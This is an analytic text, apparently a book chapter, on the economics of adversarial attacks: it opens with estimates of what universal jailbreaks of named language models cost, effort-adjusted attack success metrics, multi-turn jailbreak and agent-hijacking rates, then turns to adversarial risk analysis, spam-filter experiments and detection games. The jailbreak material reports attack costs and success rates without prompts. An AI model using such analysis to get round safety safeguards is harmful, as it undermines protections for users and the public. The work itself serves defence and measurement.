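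In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues estimated that cost in *AI Security Leaderboard*, their work for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. They tested four leading models on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | Estimated cost of finding one |
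|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

Their appendix on costs shows that these prices cover only the text the models process, at the provider's normal rates. They multiply the price of one attempt by the number of candidates an attacker must try and the number of attempts he needs to test each, then adjust for near-duplicates. They do not price banned accounts, replacement identities or the attacker's time, and they assume he already has FAR.AI's software.

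In the formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, this amounts to setting c_flagged to zero. Suppose a search includes 1,000 flagged requests, the provider closes an account after ten of them, and a new account costs $5. The bans would add $500, raising the cost for Grok 4.5 from $58 to $558. The number of flagged requests, the ban threshold and the account price are invented, but the example shows that bans could easily cost more than the text.

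The published cost estimates also assume that the attacker drops unpromising candidates early. In the areas where Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks, an attacker who tested every candidate in full would pay about five to eleven times as much, but the order of the models stayed the same.

Skilled attackers did much better than random search. Of 500 candidates that experts put together, 385 worked universally on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an expert can save at most the $58 or $278 that a random search costs, so an attacker who needs only one jailbreak has little reason to pay for an expert's time. Paying for one makes more sense when the attacker wants a jailbreak that covers several areas, since the experts found many more of those.

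The $14,200 figure, which needs the most care, comes from the same rule of three as the upper bound for a clean record. If a universal jailbreak exists among candidates like those tested, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least this much. The figure depends on the size of the test, so twice as many failed attempts would roughly double it. It also can't show which of the two models is harder to break.

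Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses, and say passing their test does not make a model secure. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes tests of earlier models, including GPT-5, in which his team eventually broke every leading model's safeguards, though with much more effort than before. A dedicated attacker might therefore still succeed where a low-effort search finds nothing.

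A cost of $58 is also a weak deterrent. Someone who values each answer at a dollar would recover that cost after 58 requests, or a cost of $278 after 278. An attacker who wants to cause serious harm would hardly notice either amount. The chance that the provider identifies him is more likely to deter him, but these estimates don't include it.

### Success rates that account for effort

Most tests of language models report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. This rate can change a great deal when the attacker can keep trying. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that in Cisco's tests, the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% for single messages to 73% for longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single messages but the lowest of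 all 15 models for conversations, about 8%, so a buyer who compared only the single-message rates could choose the wrong model.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose to reduce the credit for a success according to the number of extra calls to the model. A successful attack scores

1 − 0.2 (K/N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most the attack may make. A failed attack scores zero. The average over all requests replaces the success rate. They chose this measure because each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

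The penalty depends on the share of its budget an attack uses, so an attack that takes far more steps can receive a smaller penalty. Menon and Cheng gave one attack, PAIR, a budget of 20 steps and another, GCG, a budget of 250. Every PAIR score fell by exactly a fifth, the maximum, as it would if each success had used the whole budget. Against the model Vicuna, GCG's score fell by only 16%, from 54% to about 45%, which corresponds to using roughly 220 steps, about ten times PAIR's entire budget.

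The factor of 0.2 is also a choice, not an estimate of risk. If each extra call had an independent 1% chance of ending the attack, 20 extra calls would reduce the attack's expected value by 18% and 220 would reduce it by 89%. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary success rate alongside theirs. A reader who also knows the number of calls can then apply a penalty that fits the system.

A second measure keeps the attacker's effort in its original units. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, divide the average effort per request by the success rate, which gives the effort per successful jailbreak:

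effort per success = average effort / success rate

If an attacker averages six attempts per request and succeeds on 20% of requests, each success takes 30 attempts on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of an attempt gives the cost per success, which an expected-utility model can use directly.

Miah and colleagues use this measure to test a defence that makes a small language model assess the whole conversation before each answer. Depending on the attack, each success took between 3.1 and 122 times as much effort as it did against the undefended model. Effort is counted in messages for some attacks and in complete attempts for others, so only the multiples can be compared across attacks.

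The multiple of 122 seems less certain given that the attack succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7%). A third success would have reduced the multiple to about 81, and only one success would have raised it to about 244. Effort per success is least reliable when a defence works well, because the estimate then depends on a few successes.

Menon and Cheng describe two other measures. *Risk Under Pressure* measures the attacker's effort in computation, and *Expected Harm* weights the severity of a harmful act by how likely someone is to carry it out. Computation is a reasonable measure of c₀ for an attacker who runs his own large models, but it doesn't account for flagged queries.

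The simplest solution is to fix the number of attempts in advance. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security company Gray Swan measures how often attackers can take over an AI agent within 15 attempts by hiding instructions in the material it reads. In December 2026, the rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

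The Nvidia model's rate is 41 times the Google model's, but the difference in effort is probably greater. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.16% chance of success against the Google model and 17% against the Nvidia model. An attacker would need about 645 attempts on average against the Google model and six against the Nvidia model. If each failed attempt carried a risk of detection, the attacker would take that risk more than a hundred times as often against the Google model.

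None of these measures separates the cost of finding an attack from the cost of using it again. A draft framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, comes closer. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft rates how easy a jailbreak is to discover and how easy it is to deploy, each from zero to three. These ratings correspond roughly to S and the cost of each later use, but a four-step scale isn't enough to work out how many uses an attacker needs to break even.

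## Forecasting an attacker whose values and beliefs are unknown

A defender who assumes the values most favourable to the attacker can find out whether an attack might be worthwhile, but not which version x' to expect. Predicting x' is harder because attackers differ and the defender can't see what any of them wants or believes.

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua and two co-authors introduced in 2009, treats the attacker's utilities and beliefs as random quantities. The defender imagines many possible attackers, works out the best attack for each, and counts how often each attack comes up. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues contrast this with standard game theory, which assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs, or at least that both sides agree on how likely the possible payoffs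 are. They consider both assumptions unrealistic in security, where people hide information.

The three versions of the $200 payment illustrate such a forecast. The different device type costs ten cents and has p = 0.17, the different card costs $20 and has p = 0.05, and the elaborate disguise costs $80 and has p = 0.02. Suppose the defender knows all this but not the loss L, and thinks any value from $0 to $6,000 is equally likely. For a single payment, a fraudster who would lose less than $1,800 does best with the different card. One who would lose between $1,800 and $5,800 does best with the disguise, and one who would lose more than that doesn't attempt the payment.

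The forecast probabilities are therefore 30% for a different card, 67% for the disguise and 3% for no attack. A defender who used only the average loss of $3,000 would always predict the disguise and be wrong for 33% of the fraudsters.

### From one attacker's calculation to a forecast

Naveiro and colleagues apply this idea to a classifier that sorts messages into malicious and innocent. Their attacker changes only malicious messages. He has some belief about the probability p that the classifier will label x' malicious, and if he is unsure of p, only the mean of that belief, p̄, enters his expected utility:

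EU(x') = u_pass − p̄(u_pass − u_caught)

Setting u_pass = g − c and u_caught = −c − L gives the formula for an attacker who forfeits the gain when detected. Here p covers only the classifier's immediate verdict, so a defender who also wants to model later detection has to add it.

The defender doesn't know these utilities, so she gives each a probability distribution. Naveiro and colleagues model the gain and the loss with gamma distributions, which cover positive numbers and let the modeller set the mean and the spread separately. In their spam experiment, the attacker gains an average of 5 when a message gets through and loses an average of 5 when it is stopped, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding a word subtracts between 0.4 and 0.6.

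The attacker's belief p̄ is harder to model. Naveiro and colleagues start from r, the probability the classifier assigns to x' being malicious, and spread the attacker's possible beliefs around it with a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. For a mean r and a variance v, its two parameters are

δ₁ = rn and δ₂ = (1 − r)n, where n = r(1 − r)/v − 1

If r = 0.3 and v = 0.01, then n = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20, which gives Beta(6, 14). The standard deviation is 0.1, so most of the simulated attackers estimate their risk at between 0.1 and 0.5.

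Using r this way is a rough shortcut, because r measures how likely the message is to be malicious, not how likely the classifier is to label it malicious. A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 lets through a message with r = 0.3, so an attacker who knew the filter exactly would estimate his risk as zero.

To simulate an attacker, the defender draws a gain, a loss, a cost, an attitude to risk and a set of beliefs, then finds the version of x that maximises that attacker's expected utility. She repeats this K times. If 620 of 1,000 simulated attackers turn x into x', she estimates the probability of that change as 62%.

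Finally, she uses these shares to classify the message she has received. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she labels x' malicious when

P(mal) Σ s(x → x') P(x | mal) > P(inn) P(x' | inn)

Here P(mal) and P(inn) are the overall shares of malicious and innocent messages, and s(x → x') is the forecast share of attackers who turn x into x'. The sum runs over every original x that could have become x', including x' itself.

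An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a filter sees two kinds of message, identical except that one contains the word "meeting", and the forecast is that 80% of spammers whose message lacks the word will add it:

| Message | Spam before the attack | Spam after the attack | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "meeting" | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| With "meeting" | 2 | 26 | 10 |

An ordinary filter trained on the original messages blocks messages without the word and passes those with it. After the attack, it makes 38 errors: it blocks 12 legitimate messages and misses 26 spam messages. The revised filter passes messages without the word and blocks those with it, and makes only 16 errors. Both changes reduce errors. Passing messages without the word helps because a suspicious message without it is now more likely to be legitimate than spam.

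### One attempt or ten

The Beta distribution above describes the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's average estimate. The attacker may also be unsure of the risk, and the same distribution can describe his belief. This uncertainty doesn't affect his decision about a single attempt, because expected utility is linear in p. A risk-neutral attacker with the belief Beta(6, 14) acts as if he knew that p was 0.3, the mean of that distribution.

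This changes when he makes several attempts. If p is exactly 0.3, the chance of surviving ten attempts is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If p is unknown but the same for all ten, the chance is

14/20 × 15/21 × … × 23/29 = 5.7%

Each success is evidence that the detection probability p is low, so the attacker's estimated chance of surviving the next attempt rises from 70% on the first to 79% on the tenth. If each attempt had its own independent p, the estimated chance of surviving all ten would fall to 2.8%.

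Uncertainty can therefore make a campaign worthwhile when a single attempt isn't. In the running example, a fraudster who knows that p = 0.15 expects to make nothing from either one payment or a campaign that ends at the first detection. If he instead believes that p follows Beta(7.5, 42.5), which has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.05, one payment is still worth nothing, but the campaign is worth about $157 because campaigns last much longer when p is low. A bank that keeps fraudsters uncertain about p may encourage some of them to try a series of payments.

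### Attitudes to risk

Naveiro and colleagues assume that the attacker likes risk and values a net payoff w at e^(ρw), where a larger ρ means a stronger taste for risk. They don't work out the risk-averse case, for which the matching formula is −e^(−ρw).

With ρ = 0.001 per dollar, a risk-averse person would pay about $434 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $1,000, and a risk-seeking person would want the same amount to give it up. The table applies both attitudes to the running example, assuming that an attacker who is detected forfeits the gain. The last three columns give the certain sum that the attacker would value as much as the attack.

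| Attitude | p* | p = 0.05, L = $1,000 | p doubled | L doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.085 | $70 | −$29 | −$157 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.15 | $120 | $60 | $70 |
| Risk-seeking | 0.24 | $144 | $108 | $135 |

Doubling either p or L deters the risk-averse attacker, but doubling L has the larger effect. The other two attackers respond more to doubling p, although neither change is enough to deter them.

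Becker's result, that a small rise in p deters more than the same percentage rise in L only if the offender likes risk, holds when the attacker keeps his gain. If he forfeits it, p deters more even for a risk-neutral attacker, and also for a mildly risk-averse one, as long as

1 − e^(−ρ(g + L)) > ρL

In the running example, this holds for ρ up to about 0.00031. Someone with that ρ would pay $154 to avoid the coin toss. So evidence that offenders respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment doesn't necessarily mean that they like risk.

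Under the risk-seeking formula, there is also a limit to how much a penalty can deter. As L grows, e^(−ρL) approaches zero, so further increases have little effect. With ρ = 0.001, no penalty deters the $200 fraud while p is below 0.165. The effect is much stronger in the spam experiment, where ρ is 0.5 in the units used there. Counting the deduction for one extra word, a risk-neutral spammer who could choose to send nothing would stop at p = 0.45, and a risk-seeking one would stop at p = 0.90.

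Assuming that attackers like risk is cautious if the defender wants to know whether anyone will attack, but it can badly distort a forecast of how they will attack. In the forecast with an unknown L, if every fraudster had a risk-seeking ρ of 0.001, all of them would use the different card, and none would pay for the disguise or stay away.

### The spam experiments

Naveiro and colleagues tested their method on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded only which of 54 words each email contained. They trained an ordinary naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, on three quarters of the emails. A simulated spammer then added at most one word to each spam message in the remaining quarter. They repeated the test 100 times with different splits.

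The table gives the results when both kinds of error count equally and the defender is only slightly unsure of the spammer's beliefs. The figures for unattacked emails come from *Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*. The published tables list the ordinary filter's false-positive rate as 68%, but the filter's accuracy implies that this is a misprint for about 6.8%.

| | Accuracy | Legitimate emails flagged | Spam missed |
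|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Ordinary filter, attacked | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Revised filter, attacked | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

The revised filter did better under attack than the ordinary filter did when there was no attack. Naveiro and colleagues explain the drop in false alarms as in the "meeting" example. Adding a word took so little effort that the spammer rarely left a message unaltered, so an unaltered message that looked like spam was probably legitimate.

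This was a favourable test because the spammer's true gain, loss, cost and attitude to risk were exactly the averages the defender had assumed. The defender's uncertainty about the gain was also small, with a standard deviation of 2% of the mean.

In a second, harder test, Naveiro and colleagues gave the spammer beliefs about p that differed from the ones the defender expected, and compared the revised filter with one that assumed a single known belief. When the spammer's beliefs were close to the expected ones, the two filters did about equally well, and allowing for too much uncertainty reduced accuracy. When his beliefs were further off, the revised filter did better, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout the test. The researchers didn't run the same test with wrong assumptions about his gains or costs.

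They also let the spammer add two words and used two more collections of emails. To save time, they had the revised filter use a sample of half the possible originals.

| Emails | Accuracy, ordinary filter | Accuracy, revised filter | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, revised filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
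| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

On Ling-Spam, the ordinary filter missed every spam message and was still 80% accurate, because most of the emails were legitimate. On Enron-Spam, the revised filter flagged 13.2% of legitimate emails, which is less than half the ordinary filter's rate but still far too high for a working inbox.

### Extending the method to other classifiers

The first method requires an estimate of how common each original message is among spam. Naive Bayes provides this estimate, but many classifiers only return a score for each message. *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) handles these classifiers by sampling the original messages that x' could have come from.

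The defender draws a message from a model of normal traffic and decides at random, using the classifier's score, whether to treat it as malicious. If she treats it as malicious, she simulates what an attacker would do to it. She keeps the original message only if the result closely resembles x', the message she received. Once she has enough of these originals, she averages the classifier's scores for them and uses the average in place of the score for x'.

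In *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020) tested this on the original set of emails with four kinds of classifier. The spammer could add or remove up to two words, and the defender sampled 20 possible original versions of each message.

| Classifier | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% | 92.4% |
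| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% | 82.0% |

The defence recovered nearly all the lost accuracy for logistic regression but only a third of it for the neural network.

The email test leaves out much of the attacker's calculation that the first experiments included. Rios Insua and colleagues assign a value of 1 to a message that passes and 0 to one that fails, with no penalty for changing the message. The spammer therefore picks the version with the lowest p. Any other positive gain or loss would lead to the same choice, so the results show how well the defender copes with unknown beliefs, but not with unknown values.

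The same group has also moved the simulation into training, so that the model learns from a mixture of clean and attacked messages. This raised accuracy under attack from 70.5% to 94.6% for logistic regression and from 63.6% to 96.0% for a neural network. Both results are higher than the same models' accuracy on clean emails without the defence. But the test again used a spammer who changed at most two words, so it doesn't show how well the defence works against attacks that weren't included in training. *A framework for robustifying linear regression models against adversarial manipulations* (Arce, Lopez Amado and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for models that predict a number instead of a class.

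### Beliefs about beliefs

The attacker's estimate of p depends on how he expects the defender to classify x'. Her classification depends on what she expects him to do, which again depends on his estimate of p, so the chain of reasoning has no end. *Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis* recommends following this chain until the defender has no more information to use, then assigning a noninformative distribution. Naveiro and colleagues stop almost at once, by centring the attacker's belief on r.

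A defender who stops anticipating the attacker's responses too early can make more errors than one who never anticipates them. In the "meeting" example, the revised filter passes messages without the word. A spammer who works this out will leave his message unchanged, and the filter will then miss 30 spam messages and block 10 legitimate ones. That is 40 errors, compared with 38 for the ordinary filter when it failed to anticipate the first attack. Equilibrium models avoid the endless chain of responses, but usually by assuming that the payoffs are known.

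### Choosing the distributions

A distribution that expresses no opinion can still make a strong prediction. Suppose the defender has no idea what a fraudster believes about the three versions of the $200 payment, so she treats every p̄ from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each of them, independently. With L = $1,000, he considers the different device type worthwhile only if he puts its p below about 0.167. The limits are 0.15 for the different card and 0.10 for the disguise. The chance that he rejects all three is

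0.833 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.64

The defender would forecast that nearly two thirds of fraudsters stay away, although she claimed at first to know nothing about their beliefs. Her forecast also depends on how many versions she thinks of. With ten versions that each break even at 0.15, she would forecast that only 20% stay away.

Centring the beliefs on the classifier's own estimate assumes that attackers are right on average, but the surveys of ordinary crime found almost no relationship between perceived and actual punishment. If fraudsters are similar, the defender needs to allow for errors that attackers share as well as individual ones.

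Naveiro and colleagues also exclude Beta distributions with peaks near 0 and 1 because, they argue, such beliefs make no sense in their setting. Such beliefs could make sense if a bank relies on fixed rules. A fraudster may believe that the bank has a rule against his method and will almost certainly catch him, or that it has no such rule and he is almost safe. If the defender can't tell which he believes, a distribution with two peaks describes her uncertainty better than one with a single peak at 0.3.

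The defender could improve her distributions by watching what attackers do. Naveiro and colleagues suggest this for repeated attacks but leave it to future work. But she mostly sees the attacks she detects. In the forecast with an unknown L, 31% of the fraudsters who attack use the different card. Because this attack is more likely to be caught than the disguise, it would make up 53% of detected frauds. A defender who took 53% as the share among all attacks would conclude that fraudsters have less to lose than they do.

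### Computing cost

To classify one message, the defender has to simulate K attackers for every original the message could have come from. If the attacker can change at most two of 54 words, there are 1,486 possible originals, so with K = 1,000 the defender needs about 1.5 million simulations. If the attacker can change any number of words, there are 2⁵⁴ possible originals, or about 18 million billion. Listing every possible original is also infeasible for images.

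Naveiro and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling the originals and stopping as soon as the answer is clear enough. In the one-word experiment, sampling half of the full set lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5% and typically halved the time. With a sample of one tenth, accuracy fell to 84.1% and the method missed 37% of the spam, still less than the 50% that the ordinary filter missed. Spreading the work over 16 processor cores made the method almost five times as fast.

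Simulating attacks during training avoids most of this work when a message arrives. But, as Rios Insua and colleagues point out, the defender then has to retrain the model whenever her view of the attacker changes. For card payments she may have to use this approach anyway, at least in the first check, which must finish in about a tenth of a second. The slower simulation would fit better in the second check, which runs after the payment and decides which cases go to investigators.

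## Setting a detector when the attacker reacts to it

A forecast of attackers' behaviour can help the defender choose a detector, but the new detector then changes that behaviour. Suppose a bank lets all payments through without review, and fraudsters send $200 payments. The bank considers a rule that holds every payment above $100 for review by an investigator. In a test on past frauds, the rule catches all of them, so the detection probability p appears to be 1. Once fraudsters learn about the rule, they send $80 payments instead, and it catches none.

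To choose a threshold, the bank therefore has to work out which attacks each one would bring.

### Best responses and equilibrium

Suppose the bank decides each day whether to review payments above $100, and the fraudster decides whether to send $200 or $80. A review always catches the fraud in time to stop the goods, and the fraudster also loses $1,000. Disguising either payment costs him $20. Reviews cost the bank an average of $50 per fraud attempt in staff time and annoyed customers. (All these numbers are invented.)

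| | Bank reviews | Bank doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| $200 payment | Fraudster loses $1,020, bank loses $50 | Fraudster makes $180, bank loses $200 |
| $80 payment | Fraudster makes $60, bank loses $130 | Fraudster makes $60, bank loses $80 |

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the bank reviews, the fraudster's best response is to send $80. The bank's best response to that is to stop reviewing, after which the fraudster goes back to $200 and the bank starts reviewing again. For any pair of fixed choices, at least one player would want to switch.

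Each player can instead use a mixed strategy, choosing at random with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, mixed or not, that are best responses to each other. If the bank reviews with probability s, a $200 payment is worth 180 − 1,200s dollars to the fraudster. At s = 0.10 this equals the $60 he gets from a small payment, so he is indifferent between them. The bank is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing when a quarter of the fraudster's payments are large, because it then loses an average of $110 either way. These two probabilities form the only equilibrium.

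Each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs, so doubling the fraudster's loss on detection to $2,000 doesn't change how often he sends a large payment. He still does so a quarter of the time, while the bank reviews on about 5.5% of days instead of 10% and its average loss remains $110. Cheaper reviews do reduce large frauds. If reviews cost $20 per attempt instead of $50, the share of large payments falls to 10% and the bank's average loss falls to $92.

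### A random threshold on the attacker's reward

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a game in which both sides have many more choices. A user produces some pattern of behaviour v, such as the number of times he accesses a valuable server. If he is an attacker, he receives a reward R(v), which he keeps even if the defender detects him, and he loses c_d on detection:

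U_A = R(v) − c_d if the detector flags v, and U_A = R(v) if it doesn't

If R is g − c and c_d is L, this is the earlier formula for an attacker who keeps the gain.

The defender can't see who is an attacker. She knows only that a share a of users are attackers, and that a normal user produces each pattern v with a known probability P(v). Each false alarm costs her c_fa. Her payoff per attacker is

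U_D = −U_A − [(1 − a)/a] × c_fa × (share of normal users flagged)

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, recovers c_d when she detects him, and also loses from false alarms. The fraction (1 − a)/a is the number of normal users per attacker, which is four if one user in five is an attacker.

A fixed classifier usually fails here for the same reason as in the bank example. The attacker would pick the most rewarding pattern that passes, and the defender would then want to flag it. She has to randomise, and the attacker's payoffs determine how. All the patterns he uses must be worth the same amount to him, because otherwise he would drop the worse ones. If that amount is U, the probability of detection for each pattern must satisfy

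R(v) − p(v)c_d = U, so p(v) = (R(v) − U)/c_d

The probability of detection rises linearly with the reward. The defender can achieve this by choosing a threshold at random and flagging any pattern whose reward reaches it. Each threshold above the lowest one she uses gets a probability equal to the increase in reward from the next-lowest pattern, divided by c_d. With 101 patterns of different value, there are 2¹⁰¹ ways to choose which ones to flag, but Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only 102 thresholds.

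These thresholds apply to the attacker's reward, whereas an ordinary detector applies its threshold to a score for how suspicious a pattern looks. A rare pattern that earns an attacker little may look suspicious, but flagging it would produce only false alarms, because no attacker would use it. A standard classifier such as logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between the classes, will therefore do worse than the random threshold unless a threshold on the attacker's reward happens to give a boundary of the same shape.

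The defender's payoffs, in turn, determine how often the attacker uses each pattern. If she sometimes flags v and sometimes doesn't, the benefit of catching attackers who use it must equal the cost of the false alarms. This gives

attacker's probability of using v = [(1 − a)/a] × (c_fa/c_d) × P(v)

The attacker copies the frequencies of normal behaviour, but only among the patterns with the highest rewards. If he used one of these patterns more often, the defender would always flag it.

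In one numerical example, users have 100 opportunities to access a server, and normal users take 20 of them on average. Each access is worth 1 to an attacker, detection costs him 120, a false alarm costs the defender 140, and one user in five is an attacker. Applying the formulas to these values gives the following equilibrium:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Fewest accesses an attacker makes | 23 |
| Average accesses per attacker | 25.5 |
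| Probability of detection at 23 accesses | 0% |
| Probability of detection at 100 accesses | 64% |
| Share of attackers detected | 2.1% |
| Share of normal users flagged | 0.45% |

Most of the detector's benefit comes from deterring attacks, which a count of detected attacks leaves out. The detector flags nobody 36% of the time and has a true-positive rate of only 2.1%, but without it every attacker would access the server 100 times. With it, the defender loses an average of 25.5 per attacker, including losses from false alarms. If she used a fixed threshold that attackers knew, her best choice would be to flag everyone with 32 or more accesses, and she would lose about 33 per attacker.

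The model assumes that an attacker keeps his reward even when he is detected, so it fits only some systems. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that a spammer earns nothing from an email that the filter blocks. Malicious phone apps fit better, because they can make money before the app store removes them. The proofs also require c_d to be the same for every attack, which rules out tax fines that rise with the amount evaded.

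If detection forfeits the gain, the fraudster's side of the calculation still works. (This extension is original, and it doesn't establish the full equilibrium.) To keep every payment worth $60 to a fraudster with c = $20 and L = $1,000, the bank needs these probabilities of detection:

| Payment | If he keeps the gain | If detection forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| $500 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
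| $1,000 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Stopping the goods in time halves the detection rate that the bank needs for $1,000 payments, but makes little difference for $200 ones.

*Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) studies a related game in which the attacker gains only if he escapes detection. He chooses how to behave, and the defender sees n independent samples of his behaviour before deciding whether they came from an attacker or a normal user. At equilibrium she can use a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the samples are in each case. Under some further assumptions, her errors shrink exponentially as n grows. A long record of payments can therefore expose a fraudster even if one payment may reveal very little about him. The record would be useless if he could behave exactly like a normal user, but the model does not allow this.

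The same trade-off appears in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026), where an attacker feeds false traffic data to a navigation app. The defender tries to minimise drivers' total travel time plus a penalty for each false alarm. This penalty lets a detector learn to ignore ordinary congestion.

### When an attack may not pay

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, let the attacker stay away, and ask whether the defender should bother with a more robust model. Each attack costs O to run, brings in R₊ if it succeeds and costs a further R₋ if it fails. If it succeeds with probability A, its expected payoff is

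−O − R₋(1 − A) + R₊A

Setting this to zero and collecting the terms in A gives A(R₊ + R₋) = O + R₋. The attack therefore pays only if its success rate is above

A* = (O + R₋)/(R₊ + R₋)

With O = $20, R₊ = $200 and R₋ = $1,000, the attack has to succeed at least 85% of the time to break even, which corresponds to the earlier break-even detection probability of 15%. If failure costs nothing and an attempt costs ten cents, one success in 2,000 attempts is enough.

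Samsinger and colleagues expect real attackers to be closer to the second case, because most failed attacks go unpunished. A rational attacker would then attack as often as possible, whichever model the defender used. The defender's choice of model depends mainly on how many of her inputs the attacker can alter.

Robustness has a price, because the defences they considered all reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a share ρ of inputs are adversarial examples, a model's overall accuracy is

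(1 − ρ) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + ρ × accuracy on attacked inputs

The more robust model is therefore better only if

ρ > Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob)

where Δacc is the accuracy it loses on ordinary inputs and Δrob is the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. For a well-known image classifier from 2017, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Samsinger and colleagues calculate that this model is worth using only if more than about 17% of inputs are adversarial examples. At that point, out of 1,000 images, it gets about 66 more of the ordinary ones wrong and about 66 more of the attacked ones right. For a second set of models, trained with a cheaper method, the ordinary model was better below about 10%.

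The 17% figure applies if every mistake is equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as one on an ordinary input, the break-even share falls to about 2%, and at 100 times it falls to about 0.2%. The recorded share of European card payments that are fraudulent is 0.015%. If attacks made up the same share of inputs, a mistake on an attacked input would have to be roughly 1,400 times as harmful as an ordinary one to reach break-even. This comparison is only illustrative, because the accuracies were measured on images.

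The calculation also assumes that the two models cost the same to run, that the attacker has only one method, and that he gains nothing from the classifier's ordinary mistakes. A fraudster, however, can profit from an undisguised payment that the classifier lets through.

### Who moves first and who knows what

The equilibrium in the bank example assumes that neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. Other arrangements give quite different results for the same payoffs:

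| Arrangement | Fraudster's average profit | Bank's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side sees the other's choice first | $60 | $110 |
| Bank announces that it will review on slightly more than 10% of days | $60 | $85 |
| Bank announces that it will always review | $60 | $130 |
| Bank reviews on 10% of days, and the fraudster can see which | $168 | $193 |
| Fraudster commits to slightly under 25% large payments, and the bank responds | $90 | $110 |

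The bank does best by announcing a review rate just high enough to make the fraudster stick to small payments. It must then keep reviewing at that rate, even though stopping would save money in the short run once all the frauds are small. A fraudster who expects the bank to stop will not believe the announcement.

Random reviews also cost the bank much less than constant ones, $85 against $130. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove for a related problem that the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best fixed one, and is sometimes more accurate. But the result of each random draw has to stay secret. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes people who see which classifier was drawn before they respond from people who don't. In the bank example, a fraudster who can see the draw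 sends $200 on every day without reviews, so the bank would do better to review constantly. Drawing once a day is therefore risky, because one fraudster could learn the result and tell the others. If the bank draws separately for each payment, fraudsters have less to share.

In practice, the order of moves may depend on who adapts faster. The slower side in effect moves first, because the faster side can respond before the slower one changes again. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers can write emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, they have to choose emails that will still work after the filter has adapted.

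In the bank example, each side prefers to move first, but this isn't a general rule. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in one standard case, a logistic regression model whose inputs people can alter without changing the correct labels, both sides do better if the people move first and the model responds.

In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, announcing the defender's strategy doesn't change her loss. Her loss is the attacker's gain plus a penalty for false alarms, which he can't influence. His best response to any strategy she announces is therefore also the attack that hurts her most, and her equilibrium strategy already minimises her worst-case loss.

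### Audits and penalties

Recent work on announced checks comes mostly from strategic classification, the study of people who change a classifier's input to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant might exaggerate his income, though unlike the fraudster, he may also have an honest way to qualify.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let a lender choose both a scoring rule and an audit rate for each feature that applicants could fake. In their example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant who falls just short of the threshold, and an applicant caught cheating ends up at −1. The difference is 2, so faking a feature with detection probability p adds 2p to its cost:

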